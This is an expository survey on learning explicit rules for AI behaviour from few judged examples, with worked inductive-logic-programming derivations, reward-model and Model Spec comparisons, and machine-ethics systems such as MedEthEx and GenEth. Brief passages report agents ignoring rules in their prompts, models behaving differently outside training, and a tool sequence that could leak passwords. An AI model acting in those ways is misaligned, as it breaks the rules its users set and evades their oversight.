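# Learning explicit, human-readable rules from few examples of desired AI behaviour

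## Rules, examples and the alternative of learned weights

Rule learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes judged cases and returns a general rule that people can read. When the subject is AI behaviour, the cases are people's judgments about what an AI system should or should not do. The rule is an explicit condition, in logic, code or plain language, that specifies what the system should do or which of two actions is better. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) dates the founding of the field's best-known logical branch to Stephen Muggleton's work of 1991. In 2026 several research groups applied rule learning to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file system or a web browser.

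People who work with agents routinely approve or reject doubtful actions, and Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoSpec* that these verdicts accumulate into a record of labelled behaviour. After a few weeks, a team might have a few dozen verdicts, such as that deleting a cache folder was fine and deleting a folder of login keys was not. The team would like one general instruction that also covers the cases nobody has judged yet, but many instructions fit a few dozen verdicts. For example, "never delete login keys" and "never delete anything in a user's home folder" may both fit every verdict so far but give different answers on the next case.

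### Four kinds of example

An example here means one judged case. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define six kinds of feedback formally, and four of them matter most for learning rules:

- A label is a verdict or score on a single case: "deleting that folder was unsafe."
- A comparison picks the better of two: "asking before sending the email was better than sending it at once."
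- A demonstration shows the wanted behaviour from start to finish: the user sorts the old invoices while the system records each step.
- A correction improves on something the agent did: the user changes "delete" to "move to the archive" in the agent's plan.

Each kind of example leaves something out. The labels that Ma and colleagues use cover a whole working session, so they show that something went wrong but not which action was at fault. A demonstration doesn't list the rejected alternatives, so *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats it as a choice from all possible courses of action. A correction refers to one observed piece of behaviour, and designers generally combine corrections with other feedback, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

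*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less doubt about a person's underlying goal than demonstrations or corrections do. This is because a comparison can rank any two courses of action, whereas demonstrations and corrections only rank those that begin in the same situation. However, the proof allows comparisons across all possible behaviour, far more than a few dozen. Comparisons are also convenient because demonstrations and corrections can be converted into them. Metz and colleagues do this by ranking a corrected version above the original and a demonstration above random behaviour.

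### The usual alternative: a reward model

Most developers who hold a large stock of comparisons do not look for a rule. They train a reward model, a neural network that takes a request *x* and an answer *y* and returns one number, *r(x, y)*. The standard method, which goes back to a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry, links these numbers to people's choices:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

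Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A second round of training then makes a language model more likely to give answers with high scores.

The method works well with large amounts of data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the eight reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million comparisons. The largest, with 8 billion weights, outscored every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

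Nobody can read the result, partly because of the data. As Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a comparison records a choice but not the reason for it. The network then spreads whatever it learned from those choices over billions of weights and returns only a score.

Researchers have tried to recover the reasons for a reward model's scores afterwards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name the behaviours that earned an answer its higher score. To test each explanation, they added the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether both scores moved as predicted. Across three reward models, 38 to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Some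 of the failures may come from clumsy edits, but on these figures, most plausible explanations of a reward model's score are wrong or at least unconfirmed.

### The other alternative: rules written by hand

People can also write the rules themselves, though this takes considerable labour. The two best-known attempts for general-purpose models are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text and that many more review it. It warns that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", because honesty will eventually conflict with other values, such as warmth, and somebody has to decide in advance which takes priority. The Model Spec permits politeness but not white lies. Its writers also add worked examples for borderline cases that the wording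 of the rules doesn't settle. For instance, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one, and an answer that first demands an ethical justification counts as a violation.

Even carefully written rules can have gaps and contradictions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values and gave them to twelve models. On more than 70,000 of these, most of the models behaved substantially differently from one another. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec as it stood in 2025. All five either violated the spec or did not clearly comply on 1.1% of randomly drawn requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other. When the researchers examined such cases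 more closely, they found principles that contradict one another. Any two of the language models used as judges agreed only about 70% of the time on whether an answer complied.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is 84 pages long, according to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues). In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to talk a model out of. They also think that rules often fail to anticipate a situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly, so they mostly prefer to cultivate judgment. They expect their own text to be unclear or even contradictory in places.

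Rules for agents can also become outdated because, as Ma and colleagues note, models, tools and prompts keep changing while the rule set stays fixed. New hazards can also come from combinations of actions. Reading a password file and contacting an outside server are each routine, but doing one after the other may leak the passwords.

Learning a rule from cases falls between writing a rule by hand and training a reward model. People supply verdicts, as they do for a reward model, and get back text they can edit, like a rule they wrote themselves. They also have to supply the vocabulary.

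### How to read a logical rule

Cropper and Dumančić introduce the notation with a toy problem. Four people say whether they are happy. Alice is, while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. A learning program can return this:

`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The head, to the left of `:-`, is the conclusion. The body, to the right, lists the conditions, and the comma means "and". The capital `A` is a variable that stands for anyone. The rule means that anyone who is a lego builder and enjoys lego is happy. The words `happy`, `lego_builder` and `enjoys_lego` are predicates, which are named properties or relations that can be true or false of a thing.

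The program's users told it beforehand that Alice and Bob are lego builders, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Facts and definitions given before any examples are called background knowledge. The program can use them to check possible rules against the verdicts on who is happy. "Lego builders are happy" fails because Bob builds lego but isn't happy, and "people who enjoy lego are happy" fails because Claire enjoys lego but isn't happy. The rule that lego builders who enjoy lego are happy fits all four people.

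A safety rule for an agent reads the same way. One that Ma and colleagues give as an illustration comes out in this notation as:

`block(E) :- destructive_os_inst(E), not is_temp_file(E).`

A rule might block any event `E` that is a destructive operation and does `not` target a temporary file. In logic programming, `not` means that the program cannot show that something is true. If nobody has recorded that a file is temporary, the program treats it as not temporary and blocks the deletion. This gap in the background knowledge leads to caution, but in a rule that permits whatever is "not a system file", the same kind of gap would let a dangerous action through.

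The language bias is the limit people set on which rules the learner may consider, and the hypothesis space is the set of rules that limit allows. Ma and colleagues give their system between 16 and 24 predicates per domain. If there are 20, and a rule's body may contain each predicate, its negation, or neither, there are 3²⁰ possible bodies, about 3.5 billion. Allowing at most two conditions per rule reduces that to about 800.

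A small space of possible rules is quicker to search and requires fewer examples. But if the right rule needs three conditions and the space only includes rules with fewer, no number of examples will produce it. The right rule is also out of reach if it needs a predicate the program lacks. Cropper and Dumančić show how a program can learn to find the last letter of a word if it has a predicate for "everything after the first letter", and they ask how it could do so without one. Adding many predicates does not solve the problem, because irrelevant ones make learning worse.

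### Driving, scoring and describing

The same sentence can be put to quite different uses, and it matters a good deal which one is meant.

A rule can control what an AI system does. For example, a program can check every action against the file rule above and stop those that match, so mistakes in the rule and repairs to it both take effect at once. A looser approach is to include the rule in a language model's instructions. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections into rules and inserts each one when the agent reaches the kind of situation where the rule would have prevented the original mistake. If two rules conflict and one came from the person now asking, the system prefers that one. Otherwise it prefers the rule with more corrections behind it. If neither criterion settles the conflict, it applies neither rule.

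A readable rule in the prompt is weak evidence of what an agent will do, because the model may not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured compliance using six models and 29 checks drawn from real corrections to coding agents, such as "clean temporary files before finishing". The agents met 31.6% of the checks without any rules and 55.0% when given the full list. Compliance rose to 70.1% when the researchers gave each rule explicit conditions and had a checker examine the agent's work.

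Developers can instead use rules to score a model's behaviour during training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade answers against a set of rules and used the grades as part of the training reward. Their method needed only a small amount of human data and reached 97.1 on an F1 measure that balances usefulness and safety, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The finished model still consists of weights, so a reader can learn from the rules only what the training aimed at. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

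Finally, a rule may only describe a trained agent, in which case editing the rule does not change the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules of this kind from recordings of what an agent did in each situation. The value of such a rule depends on its fidelity, which is how often its output matches that of the network it describes.

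### The methods and what people claim for them

Four families of methods produce such rules. Inductive logic programming (ILP) looks for logical rules that, together with background knowledge, imply the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Program synthesis searches for code that handles all the examples correctly. Rule extraction starts with a trained network and produces conditions that approximate its behaviour. The newest family uses a language model to write plain-language rules, called principles, that would account for a set of judgments.

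Some systems combine these approaches. In *RuleChef* (2026), a language model writes executable rules from examples and corrections, and the rules then run without the model.

Advocates make two main claims. The first is that a few examples are enough. Cropper and Dumančić write that ILP often learns from a single example, whereas neural networks need many. Ma and colleagues used 291 recorded sessions across two domains, and their refined rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 (1 would mean no missed hazards and no false alarms). That is far fewer examples than 26 million comparisons, but the task was also far narrower. The system also started with rules written by experts and predicates programmed by people, so human effort replaced some of the examples.

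The other claim is that people can inspect the learned rules. Cropper and Dumančić consider logic programs easy to read because logic resembles natural language, and *RuleChef* argues that nobody can certify a prediction in medicine, law or finance unless it traces back to an explicit pattern. Someone who can read a rule with two conditions may still be unable to foresee what forty such rules will do together, and the toy examples do not test this.

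Critics object that rules are brittle and cannot express enough. Ma and colleagues make the first objection about hand-written rules, which they say either block harmless work or miss real dangers. Their results suggest that learning from verdicts can reduce this problem, though a learned rule can still fail on cases its examples did not cover. Liu and colleagues make the second objection, arguing that complex human preferences "often cannot be captured through simple rules". They offer this as a reason for building reward models, but their reported benchmarks compare reward models with each other and with language models acting as judges, so the claim remains to be tested against learned rules.

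## Inductive logic programming

The lego example is a small problem in inductive logic programming (ILP). It consists of four people, facts about their jobs and hobbies, and a rule that fits their answers. A problem about an AI agent's conduct has the same kinds of parts.

### The learning task

People give an ILP system four things:

- background knowledge *B*
- positive examples *E⁺*, statements that the learned rules should make true
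- negative examples *E⁻*, statements that the learned rules should not make true
- a language bias, which fixes the hypothesis space ℋ

In the version of the task that Cropper and Dumančić describe as by far the most popular, the system has to find a set of rules *H* in ℋ such that:

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ means "entails": if everything on the left is true, the statement on the right must be true. A set of rules that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. A rule covers a case if the rule and the background knowledge together entail the conclusion for that case. Because people sometimes mislabel cases, many systems are instead designed to cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

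Most systems take the language bias as a list of mode declarations. Each declaration specifies a predicate, whether it may appear in the head or the body of a rule, how often it may appear, and the types of its arguments. For example, `modeb(2, parent(+person,-person))` allows `parent` in a body at most twice, because nobody has more than two parents.

### An assistant that learns when to ask

Suppose an office assistant has to learn when to ask its user for permission. Its background knowledge describes each action with four predicates. An action is `irreversible` if nobody can undo it, `external` if it reaches people other than the user, `costs_money` if somebody has to pay, and `unrequested` if the user did not ask for it. The user has judged six actions:

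| Action | irreversible | external | costs_money | unrequested | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old files | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Email a client | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Buy a ticket | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Archive a message | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Propose a time on a shared calendar | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Send an email the user dictated | yes | yes | no | no | no |

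Suppose also that the language bias allows a single rule whose body may contain any combination of the four predicates, without negation. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible bodies, including the empty one, which makes the assistant ask every time.

The deletion eliminates most of them. It is a positive case with only two of the four properties, so a rule that requires `external` or `costs_money` fails to cover it. Twelve bodies drop out, and four remain. The empty body covers all three negative cases. `irreversible` alone covers the dictated email, and `unrequested` alone covers the archived message and the calendar proposal. Only one rule fits:

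`ask_first(A) :- irreversible(A), unrequested(A).`

This result depends on well-chosen negative cases. Without the dictated email, `irreversible` alone would also fit the examples, and a system that prefers short rules would return it. The assistant would then ask for permission to send an email that its user had just dictated.

If the language bias allows two rules, the six cases no longer determine a single program. The assistant could follow the rule above and also ask before anything that costs money. Both versions fit every verdict, but they give different verdicts on a refundable taxi that the user asked for. Many ILP systems choose the smaller program here. The usual justification is that if two programs have equal error on the training examples, the simpler one will make fewer errors on new examples. Cropper and Dumančić note that this is false if taken literally. It is less controversial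 to prefer simplicity for its own sake, for instance because people have to read the result.

Sixteen bodies are few enough to check by hand, but the number grows quickly. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give a formula for the largest possible number of rules:

R = h · vᵃ · Σᵢ₌₁…ₘ C(b · vᵃ, i)

Here *h* and *b* are the numbers of predicates allowed in the head and the body, *a* is the most arguments a predicate takes, *v* is the number of variables, *m* is the maximum number of conditions, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For the assistant, *R* is 15, since the formula leaves out the empty body. Allowing up to two rules per program gives 120 possible programs. If the four body predicates instead relate two things, as `sent_to(A,B)` does, and rules may use three variables and three conditions, there are up to 70,254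 rules and about 2.5 billion pairs of rules. One of Cropper and Morel's experiments had a space of roughly 10¹⁶ rules. ILP systems therefore need ways to avoid testing most of what the language bias allows.

### Progol and Aleph: starting from one example

Progol, which Muggleton published in 1995, and the similar system Aleph, from 2001, let a single example limit the search. Progol picks a positive example that no rule covers yet, say the ticket, and builds the most specific rule that explains it. This rule, known as the bottom clause, lists everything the background knowledge says about the example within the limits of the language bias:

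`ask_first(A) :- irreversible(A), external(A), costs_money(A), unrequested(A).`

The bottom clause is correct but nearly useless, because it covers only the ticket. To build a more general rule, Progol starts again from the empty body, adds conditions from the bottom clause, and uses the other examples to judge each attempt.

Aleph's default score is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones. The empty body scores 3 − 3 = 0, `unrequested` scores 3 − 2 = 1, and `irreversible` scores 3 − 1 = 2. A body with both conditions scores 3 − 0 = 3, higher than any other body. Aleph keeps that rule and removes the positive examples it covers. If any positive examples were left, Aleph would pick one and search again, but this rule covers all three, so the search ends.

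The starting example affects how many rule bodies are possible. The ticket has all four properties, so its bottom clause allows all 16 bodies. The deletion has only two properties, so its bottom clause allows four.

This approach is usually fast because each search stays close to a real case. Its drawback is that the system adds one rule at a time and never compares whole programs. Cropper and Dumančić write that Aleph offers no guarantee about the size of the program it returns or the number of examples the program covers.

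### Popper: learning from failed rules

Cropper and Morel named their system Popper after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The system repeatedly generates a program, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to rule out other programs.

A program that covers a negative example is too general. Dropping a condition or adding another rule can only make it cover more, so Popper rules out all its generalisations without discarding a correct program. A program that misses a positive example is too specific. Adding a condition can only make it cover less, so Popper rules out all its specialisations, again without discarding a correct program.

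Popper tries small programs before large ones, and it requires at least one condition in every rule. On the assistant's six cases, the search could run as follows:

| Body tested | Positive cases covered | Negative cases covered | What Popper rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `external` | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | All longer rules with this condition, and all programs containing this rule |
| `costs_money` | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All longer rules with this condition |
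| `irreversible` | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | All programs containing this rule |
| `unrequested` | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | All programs containing this rule |
| `irreversible`, `unrequested` | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Nothing, because this rule fits |

Popper tests five of the 15 bodies. The first two failures remove the other ten, seven because they contain `external` and three more because they contain `costs_money`. Testing short rules first helps because, as *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) notes, smaller programs rule out more when they fail.

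For the first step, Popper uses a solver for answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that allows rules with exceptions and whose solutions are called answer sets. Each answer set represents one candidate program, and each time a candidate fails, Popper adds a constraint that removes answer sets. Popper compares programs only by their form, treating one rule as more general than another if its head and conditions, after some renaming of variables, all appear in the other rule. This test misses some cases where one rule logically implies another, but no algorithm could detect all such cases.

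Popper tries smaller programs before larger ones, so it is guaranteed to return the smallest program that fits the examples, if one exists within the limits people set. But it has to search over whole programs, and this search can still become unmanageable when the background knowledge is large.

### Recursion and invented predicates

Some rules have to refer to themselves. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether a message to one mailing list can end up on another, when lists forward to further lists. Two rules are enough:

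`reaches(A,B) :- forwards_to(A,B).`

`reaches(A,B) :- forwards_to(A,C), reaches(C,B).`

The second rule is recursive, because its body uses the predicate it defines. Together the rules cover chains of any length. Cropper and Dumančić use the same pattern for paths through a network, and point out that a learner without recursion needs a separate rule for each length, and usually examples of each length.

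Progol and Aleph struggle with recursion because they build each rule from one example, so they need examples of both the base case and the recursive step. Popper tests the base rule and the recursive rule together. Normally, a rule that covers no positive example contributes nothing, and Popper excludes it from larger programs. But such a rule may be essential in a recursive program, so Popper has to be careful about which rules it excludes. Cropper and Morel give the example of finding the last letter of a word. A rule that handles only one-letter words covers none of the longer words in the examples, but the recursive program needs it in order to stop.

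Predicate invention means that the learner defines a new predicate which nobody gave it. With only `mother` and `father` to work with, a program needs four rules to define a grandparent, one for each combination. A system that can invent predicates needs three:

`grandparent(X,Z) :- new_1(X,Y), new_1(Y,Z).`

`new_1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).`

`new_1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).`

The invented predicate `new_1` means "parent", but a reader has to work that out from its definition. The learner also has to determine when a new predicate is worthwhile, how many arguments it should take, and whether to keep it. Some systems require the user to specify the arguments in advance, which Cropper and Dumančić say "rather defeats the point". Most of the systems they compare don't support predicate invention. Because an invented predicate is built from existing ones, it can't supply missing information. If nothing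 in the background knowledge relates to whether an action can be undone, the assistant can't invent `irreversible`.

### Rules with exceptions

The learned rule gets a seventh case wrong, in which the user has given the assistant standing permission to delete spam. Deleting today's spam is irreversible and unrequested, but the assistant doesn't need to ask first.

Adding a predicate `standing_permission` does not help as long as rules can only require properties. The spam deletion has every property that the deletion of old files has, plus one more, so any rule that covers the old files also covers the spam. The learner needs negation:

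`ask_first(A) :- irreversible(A), unrequested(A), not standing_permission(A).`

As before, `not` means that the program cannot show that something is true, so the assistant asks unless it can find a permission. This makes the logic non-monotonic, meaning a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. Once the user records a permission, it no longer follows that the assistant should ask.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that ethical rules generally hold by default and allow exceptions, which is their main reason for using ASP. The original version of Popper learned only rules without `not`, though people can work around this by supplying a predicate such as `no_standing_permission`.

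### A chatbot and a care robot

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi had already applied the idea to a customer-service chatbot. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), they gave a learner called ILED six exchanges, one at a time, each with a verdict on the chatbot's answer. In the first, the chatbot claimed without evidence that a product was a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marked this as unethical. ILED's first rule classified every answer as unethical. The second exchange contained an acceptable answer backed by evidence, and ILED narrowed the rule to answers without evidence.

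The third answer told the customer that they would become fat without the product. It exploited emotions and spread a false belief, so either could have been the reason for the bad verdict. The fourth answer appealed to emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepted it. ILED then had two rules:

`unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_support_evidence(X).`

`unethical(X) :- answer(X), spread_false_belief(X).`

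People supplied the conversations, the verdicts, the mode declarations, which allowed only three properties of an answer as conditions, and the facts about each answer, including whether it spread a false belief. In a real conversation, judging that is probably harder than applying the rule. The paper reports no accuracy figures and leaves testing in real chats to future work. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, found that ILED also fails when verdicts contradict each other.

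Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, turned to a robot in a home for older people. A resident asks the robot to take insulin from another resident, who may need it. The robot's teacher labelled six observations. Taking insulin was acceptable in the three where the robot knew that the owner was not diabetic, and unethical in the three where it did not know. The learner, XHAIL, built the most specific rule for each unethical case and generalised them to one that reads, in simplified form:

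`unethical(take_insulin, P, T) :- not not_diabetic(P, T).`

The double negative is useful because it makes the robot cautious when it doesn't know whether person `P` is diabetic. Taking insulin from `P` at time `T` is unethical unless the robot can show that `P` is not diabetic. But XHAIL had very little to choose from, because the teacher's mode declarations allowed only `not_diabetic` and its negation as conditions.

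The second case shows that a readable rule can still differ from what its authors expect. From six more labelled observations, the robot learned that it is unethical to help a resident go out while the resident is positive for COVID-19. The authors then say that the robot would refuse to take a resident to the gym if she tested positive two days ago. The rule does not support this, because it requires a positive status at the time of the outing. In the training data, one resident is positive at time 2 and may go out at time 3. The refusal would need another rule about how long a positive result counts, and the listed background knowledge contains none. Neither case includes a test on new observations.

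### Driving rules

Sharifi and Fallah (2023), in *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, used Popper to learn ten rules for highway driving. They divided the space around the car into eight sectors and defined predicates for whether each sector was occupied, how fast the vehicle in it was moving relative to the car, and whether the lanes on either side were valid. Popper learned each rule from about 1,024 labelled traffic situations, with between 25 and 43 candidate conditions to choose from. It found each rule in about four seconds or less, and all ten fitted their examples perfectly. Under one rule, changing to the left lane is better when there is a vehicle in front and the left and front-left sectors are free.

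The researchers compared the resulting driver with a neural network trained on more than 160,000 recorded situations and actions from German highways. Each drove 50 test episodes in each direction:

| | Neural network | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, left to right | 6 | 0 |
| Collisions, right to left | 8 | 0 |
| Lane changes, left to right | 3 | 40 |
| Lane changes, right to left | 4 | 38 |
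| Average speed | 109.7 km/h | 116.5 km/h |

The comparison is weaker evidence about learning than it seems. The network was trained to imitate recorded drivers, using only traffic going from left to right. The rules were learned from situations that Sharifi and Fallah constructed and labelled using their own knowledge of driving. They also wrote the acceleration formulas and the additional rules that turn the ten learned rules into a decision.

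The labels suggest that the researchers knew the rules beforehand. If every yes-or-no condition is true in half of the situations, a rule with three conditions applies to one situation in eight, and a rule with five applies to one in 32. The left-lane rule has three conditions and 128 positive examples out of 1,024, which is exactly one in eight. The matching right-lane rule has five conditions and 32 positive examples, which is exactly one in 32. So the experiment shows that Popper can recover rules a person already has in mind and that these rules produce good driving in simulation, but it doesn't show that Popper can learn how people drive from recordings.

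### Robot tasks

*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, May 2026) is the most recent of these applications and has a stricter test. It uses Popper to learn how a simulated robot should build towers from blocks. Borys and Stepanova wrote the correct rules first and used them to generate the demonstrations, so they could check whether Popper recovered the same logic.

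Popper learned three predicates in a fixed order, and each result became background knowledge for the next. It began with which material belongs at which level. One of the rules puts stone at the bottom:

`target_z(B,Z) :- material(B,M), stone(M), z1(Z).`

The second predicate defined a tower recursively. The lowest block has the right material for its level, and the remaining blocks form a tower that starts one level higher. The third described where towers may stand relative to a central position.

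The test tasks used new blocks, closed the building sites used in training and opened others. They also required a tower four blocks high, although the training towers had at most three. The recursive definition covers the taller tower unchanged, as long as the robot knows which material belongs at the fourth level. The researchers supplied that fact by hand to show that people can add a rule directly.

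On average, Popper needed 243 examples to recover all three predicates exactly and complete every test task: 40 for the materials, 166 for the towers and 37 for the sites. Each example is one entry in the learner's files, and a single demonstration can provide several. When the researchers selected the examples themselves, 77 were enough, but choosing informative examples is easier for someone who already knows the rule.

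People had to supply a good deal besides the examples. Borys and Stepanova chose the vocabulary, the three predicates to learn and their order, and the conditions allowed for each. They assumed that a method for translating the robot's surroundings into logical facts already existed, coded the overall goal by hand, and used a separate planner to turn the rules into movements. They call this dependence on manual engineering their system's main limitation.

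The task was divided into three steps to limit the size of the search. Learning it all at once would have required more background knowledge and a looser language bias, and Borys and Stepanova warn that Popper may then take unreasonably long or find no solution. Popper also can't work directly with continuous measurements such as distances, so a robot outside the simulation would need another system to convert its sensor readings into predicates.

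## Learning which of two actions is better

Most of the rules in the previous section sort actions into two groups, such as "ask first" and "go ahead". Many wishes don't fit this form. For example, an assistant booking a journey will often find several permitted routes, and its user wants the best one. A rule forbidding the others would be wrong, because one of them may be the best tomorrow. Anderson and Anderson (2015) argue similarly in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that ethical behaviour includes bringing about good outcomes as well as avoiding forbidden acts, and that developers who only block bad actions often restrict a system more than necessary.

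When people grade each option separately, they may grade many "good" even though some are better than others, as Law, Russo and Broda point out in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*. A comparison records which of two options is better. A learner can turn comparisons into a rule about pairs of actions, or into a set of penalties that ranks all the permitted options.

### Learning from four medical cases

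Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, took the first route with MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single medical dilemma. When a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, the health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The approach follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues wanted to learn a procedure for making that decision from cases on which ethicists agree.

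An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It learned from these four cases:

| The patient refuses | Better action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
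| A medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in the false belief that the cancer is gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

In the antibiotic case, accepting gets −2, −2 and +2, while trying again gets +2, +2 and −1. Each comparison also provides a negative example, because swapping the two actions reverses every sign.

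MedEthEx learned a relation called `supersedes(A1,A2)`, which means that action `A1` is ethically preferable to `A2`. It holds if the differences between the two actions satisfy at least one of four clauses:

| Clause | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

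For this dilemma, the clauses mean that the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

Harm and benefit each have three levels, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 18 possible cases. The rule learned from four of them also covers the other 14. Correctness was judged by the intuitions of two published bioethicists and the project's ethicist.

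People chose the duties and assigned the scores before learning began. A decision counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Suppose a second doctor thinks the patient with the facial growth has simply made peace with it. The autonomy score for accepting then rises from +1 to +2, the difference becomes 3, and clause 1 reverses the verdict. The rule is easy to check, but the two doctors' ethical disagreement is about the score.

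*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* rejects several competing duties and argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one, which is to achieve a good enough level of expected welfare. This would end conflicts between duties, but someone would still have to quantify welfare.

### Whether simple weights would do

A simpler method would give each duty a weight, multiply the difference in each duty by that duty's weight and add the results. Anderson and colleagues reject this method because they think weights cannot express how the duties relate to one another. Their four cases are enough to test this claim.

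Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The better action must come out ahead in every case, so the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases require:

3a > 4h + 4g

2h + 2g > 2a

The first line requires autonomy to weigh more than 1.33 times the other two duties combined, and the second requires it to weigh less than the two combined. No positive weights can satisfy both. Allowing negative weights doesn't help. If we add up the differences, counting the antibiotic case twice, the rumour case twice, the chemotherapy case four times and the surgery case once, they cancel to zero on every duty. The weighted total of this sum is therefore zero for any weights, but it would have to be positive if the weights gave each case a positive total.

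So the claim is correct for these scores, but it depends on the scale, which people also chose. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +4 on autonomy instead of +2, weights of 5, 5 and 9 would fit all four cases.

*METHAD*, a later adviser on clinical ethics, uses weights in a network of connected nodes instead of a single sum. Its developers start with random sets of connection strengths, keep the sets whose recommendations come closest to those of human ethicists, and generate new sets from them. The result consists of connection strengths rather than clauses.

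### Raising the bounds, one case at a time

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to any dilemma an ethicist enters. In their driving example, a car's automatic control must decide whether to take over from the driver. The first two cases involve the duties of preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should not take over, and the difference between the better and the worse action is (0, 0, 2). In the second, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The car should take over, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). GenEth learns from them as follows:

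1. It begins with a lower bound of −2 for every duty. No difference can be smaller than that, so this principle counts every action as preferable to every other.
2. The first case, reversed, is (0, 0, −2), and the principle must not cover it. GenEth raises the bound for autonomy to −1 and stops, because that is enough.
3. The second case, reversed, is (0, −2, 2). To exclude this as well, GenEth raises the bound for staying in lane to −1.
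4. The clause now excludes both reversed cases, but it also misses the second case itself, where the difference in autonomy is −2. GenEth adds a second clause and raises its bound for staying in lane to 1.

Under the resulting principle, one action is preferable to another if its difference is at least 1 on staying in lane, or at least −1 on both staying in lane and autonomy.

Two actions that appeared in neither case might have the same scores except that the first scores one point higher on respect for the driver's autonomy. Subtracting the second action's scores from the first's gives (0, 0, 1), which satisfies the first part of the principle, so the first action is preferable. Subtracting the other way gives (0, 0, −1), which also satisfies the first part, so the second action is preferable too. At best, the principle treats the two as equal, although respecting autonomy is one of the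 duties it includes.

The error comes from step 2. GenEth looks for the most general principle that fits, so it raised the bound only as far as the examples required. A comparison between two such actions would raise the bound to 0, but the bound for staying in lane would still have the same fault.

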